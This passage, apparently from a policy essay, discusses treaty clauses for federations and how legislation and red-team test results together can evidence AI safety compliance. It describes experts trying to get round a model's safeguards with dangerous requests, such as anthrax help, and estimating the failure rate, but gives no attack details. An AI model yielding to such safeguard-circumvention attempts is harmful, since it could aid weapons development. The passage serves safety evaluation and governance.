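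A duty to legislate when a state law lapses would do the most to make compliance last, but it is difficult to promise. One Congress cannot oblige the next to pass anything, and a new statute could take years. Congress could solve this by passing a standby law when the United States joins the treaty, with federal duties that begin on the day the state duties end. A later Congress could repeal the standby law, but it would have to do so openly. Canada could make the same promise only for subjects within federal power.

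The remaining choice is between no federal clause and a narrow one. The main weapons treaties have no such clause, and that is probably the better starting point. If Canada could not join on those terms, a narrow clause would be a reasonable concession to secure its membership. To limit the harm to verification, the treaty could require each federation to list, when it joins, the duties it cannot carry out nationally and the constitutional reason for each. The United States would have trouble finding anything important to list. Other parties could object to a federation's list when it joins rather than in the middle of a dispute.

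### What tests can show and what only law can show

An AI safety researcher might consider most of this irrelevant. Whether a model helps somebody grow anthrax depends on its training and safeguards, and no statute can show how well they work. The researcher would be right about this limit, and a report that contained only legislation would be weak.

Tests provide more direct evidence. Experts can put dangerous requests to a model, try to get round its safeguards, and compare its answers with what a novice could find without it. If testers make 200 requests and get no meaningful help, a standard rule of thumb lets them be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 percent. At that rate, 150 of 10,000 similar requests could still succeed. The estimate also assumes that the testers' requests resemble an attacker's, and it applies only to the version they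 tested.

Monitoring how people use a released model would be harder still. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult this would be, and their draft uses tests of models mainly to decide whether its limits need to change. Baker and colleagues' methods would help here by checking whether a reported test result is true of the model the developer declared. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about the whole process, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

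Testers also need access, and often only a law can guarantee it. The OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, wants to work with AI companies. But Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* points out that the OPCW cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its evaluations for outside review or disclose the results of its internal attempts to break a model's safeguards. Without a legal right of access, testers see only what the company decides to show them. A test also cannot show whether a company must keep its safeguards next year, or who could stop it from removing them.

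Laws and test results are more useful as evidence when reported together. If a country has good test results but no law, its developers are probably careful, but it has not met a duty to legislate. If it has a strict law but bad test results, the reviewer should ask whether the law is enforced and whether it requires the right safeguards.

A national report could include an annex that lists the models tested, who tested them and when, how many dangerous requests succeeded, and what the developer changed afterwards. It should also cite the law that gave the testers access. The requests themselves would have to stay secret, because they could guide an attacker.
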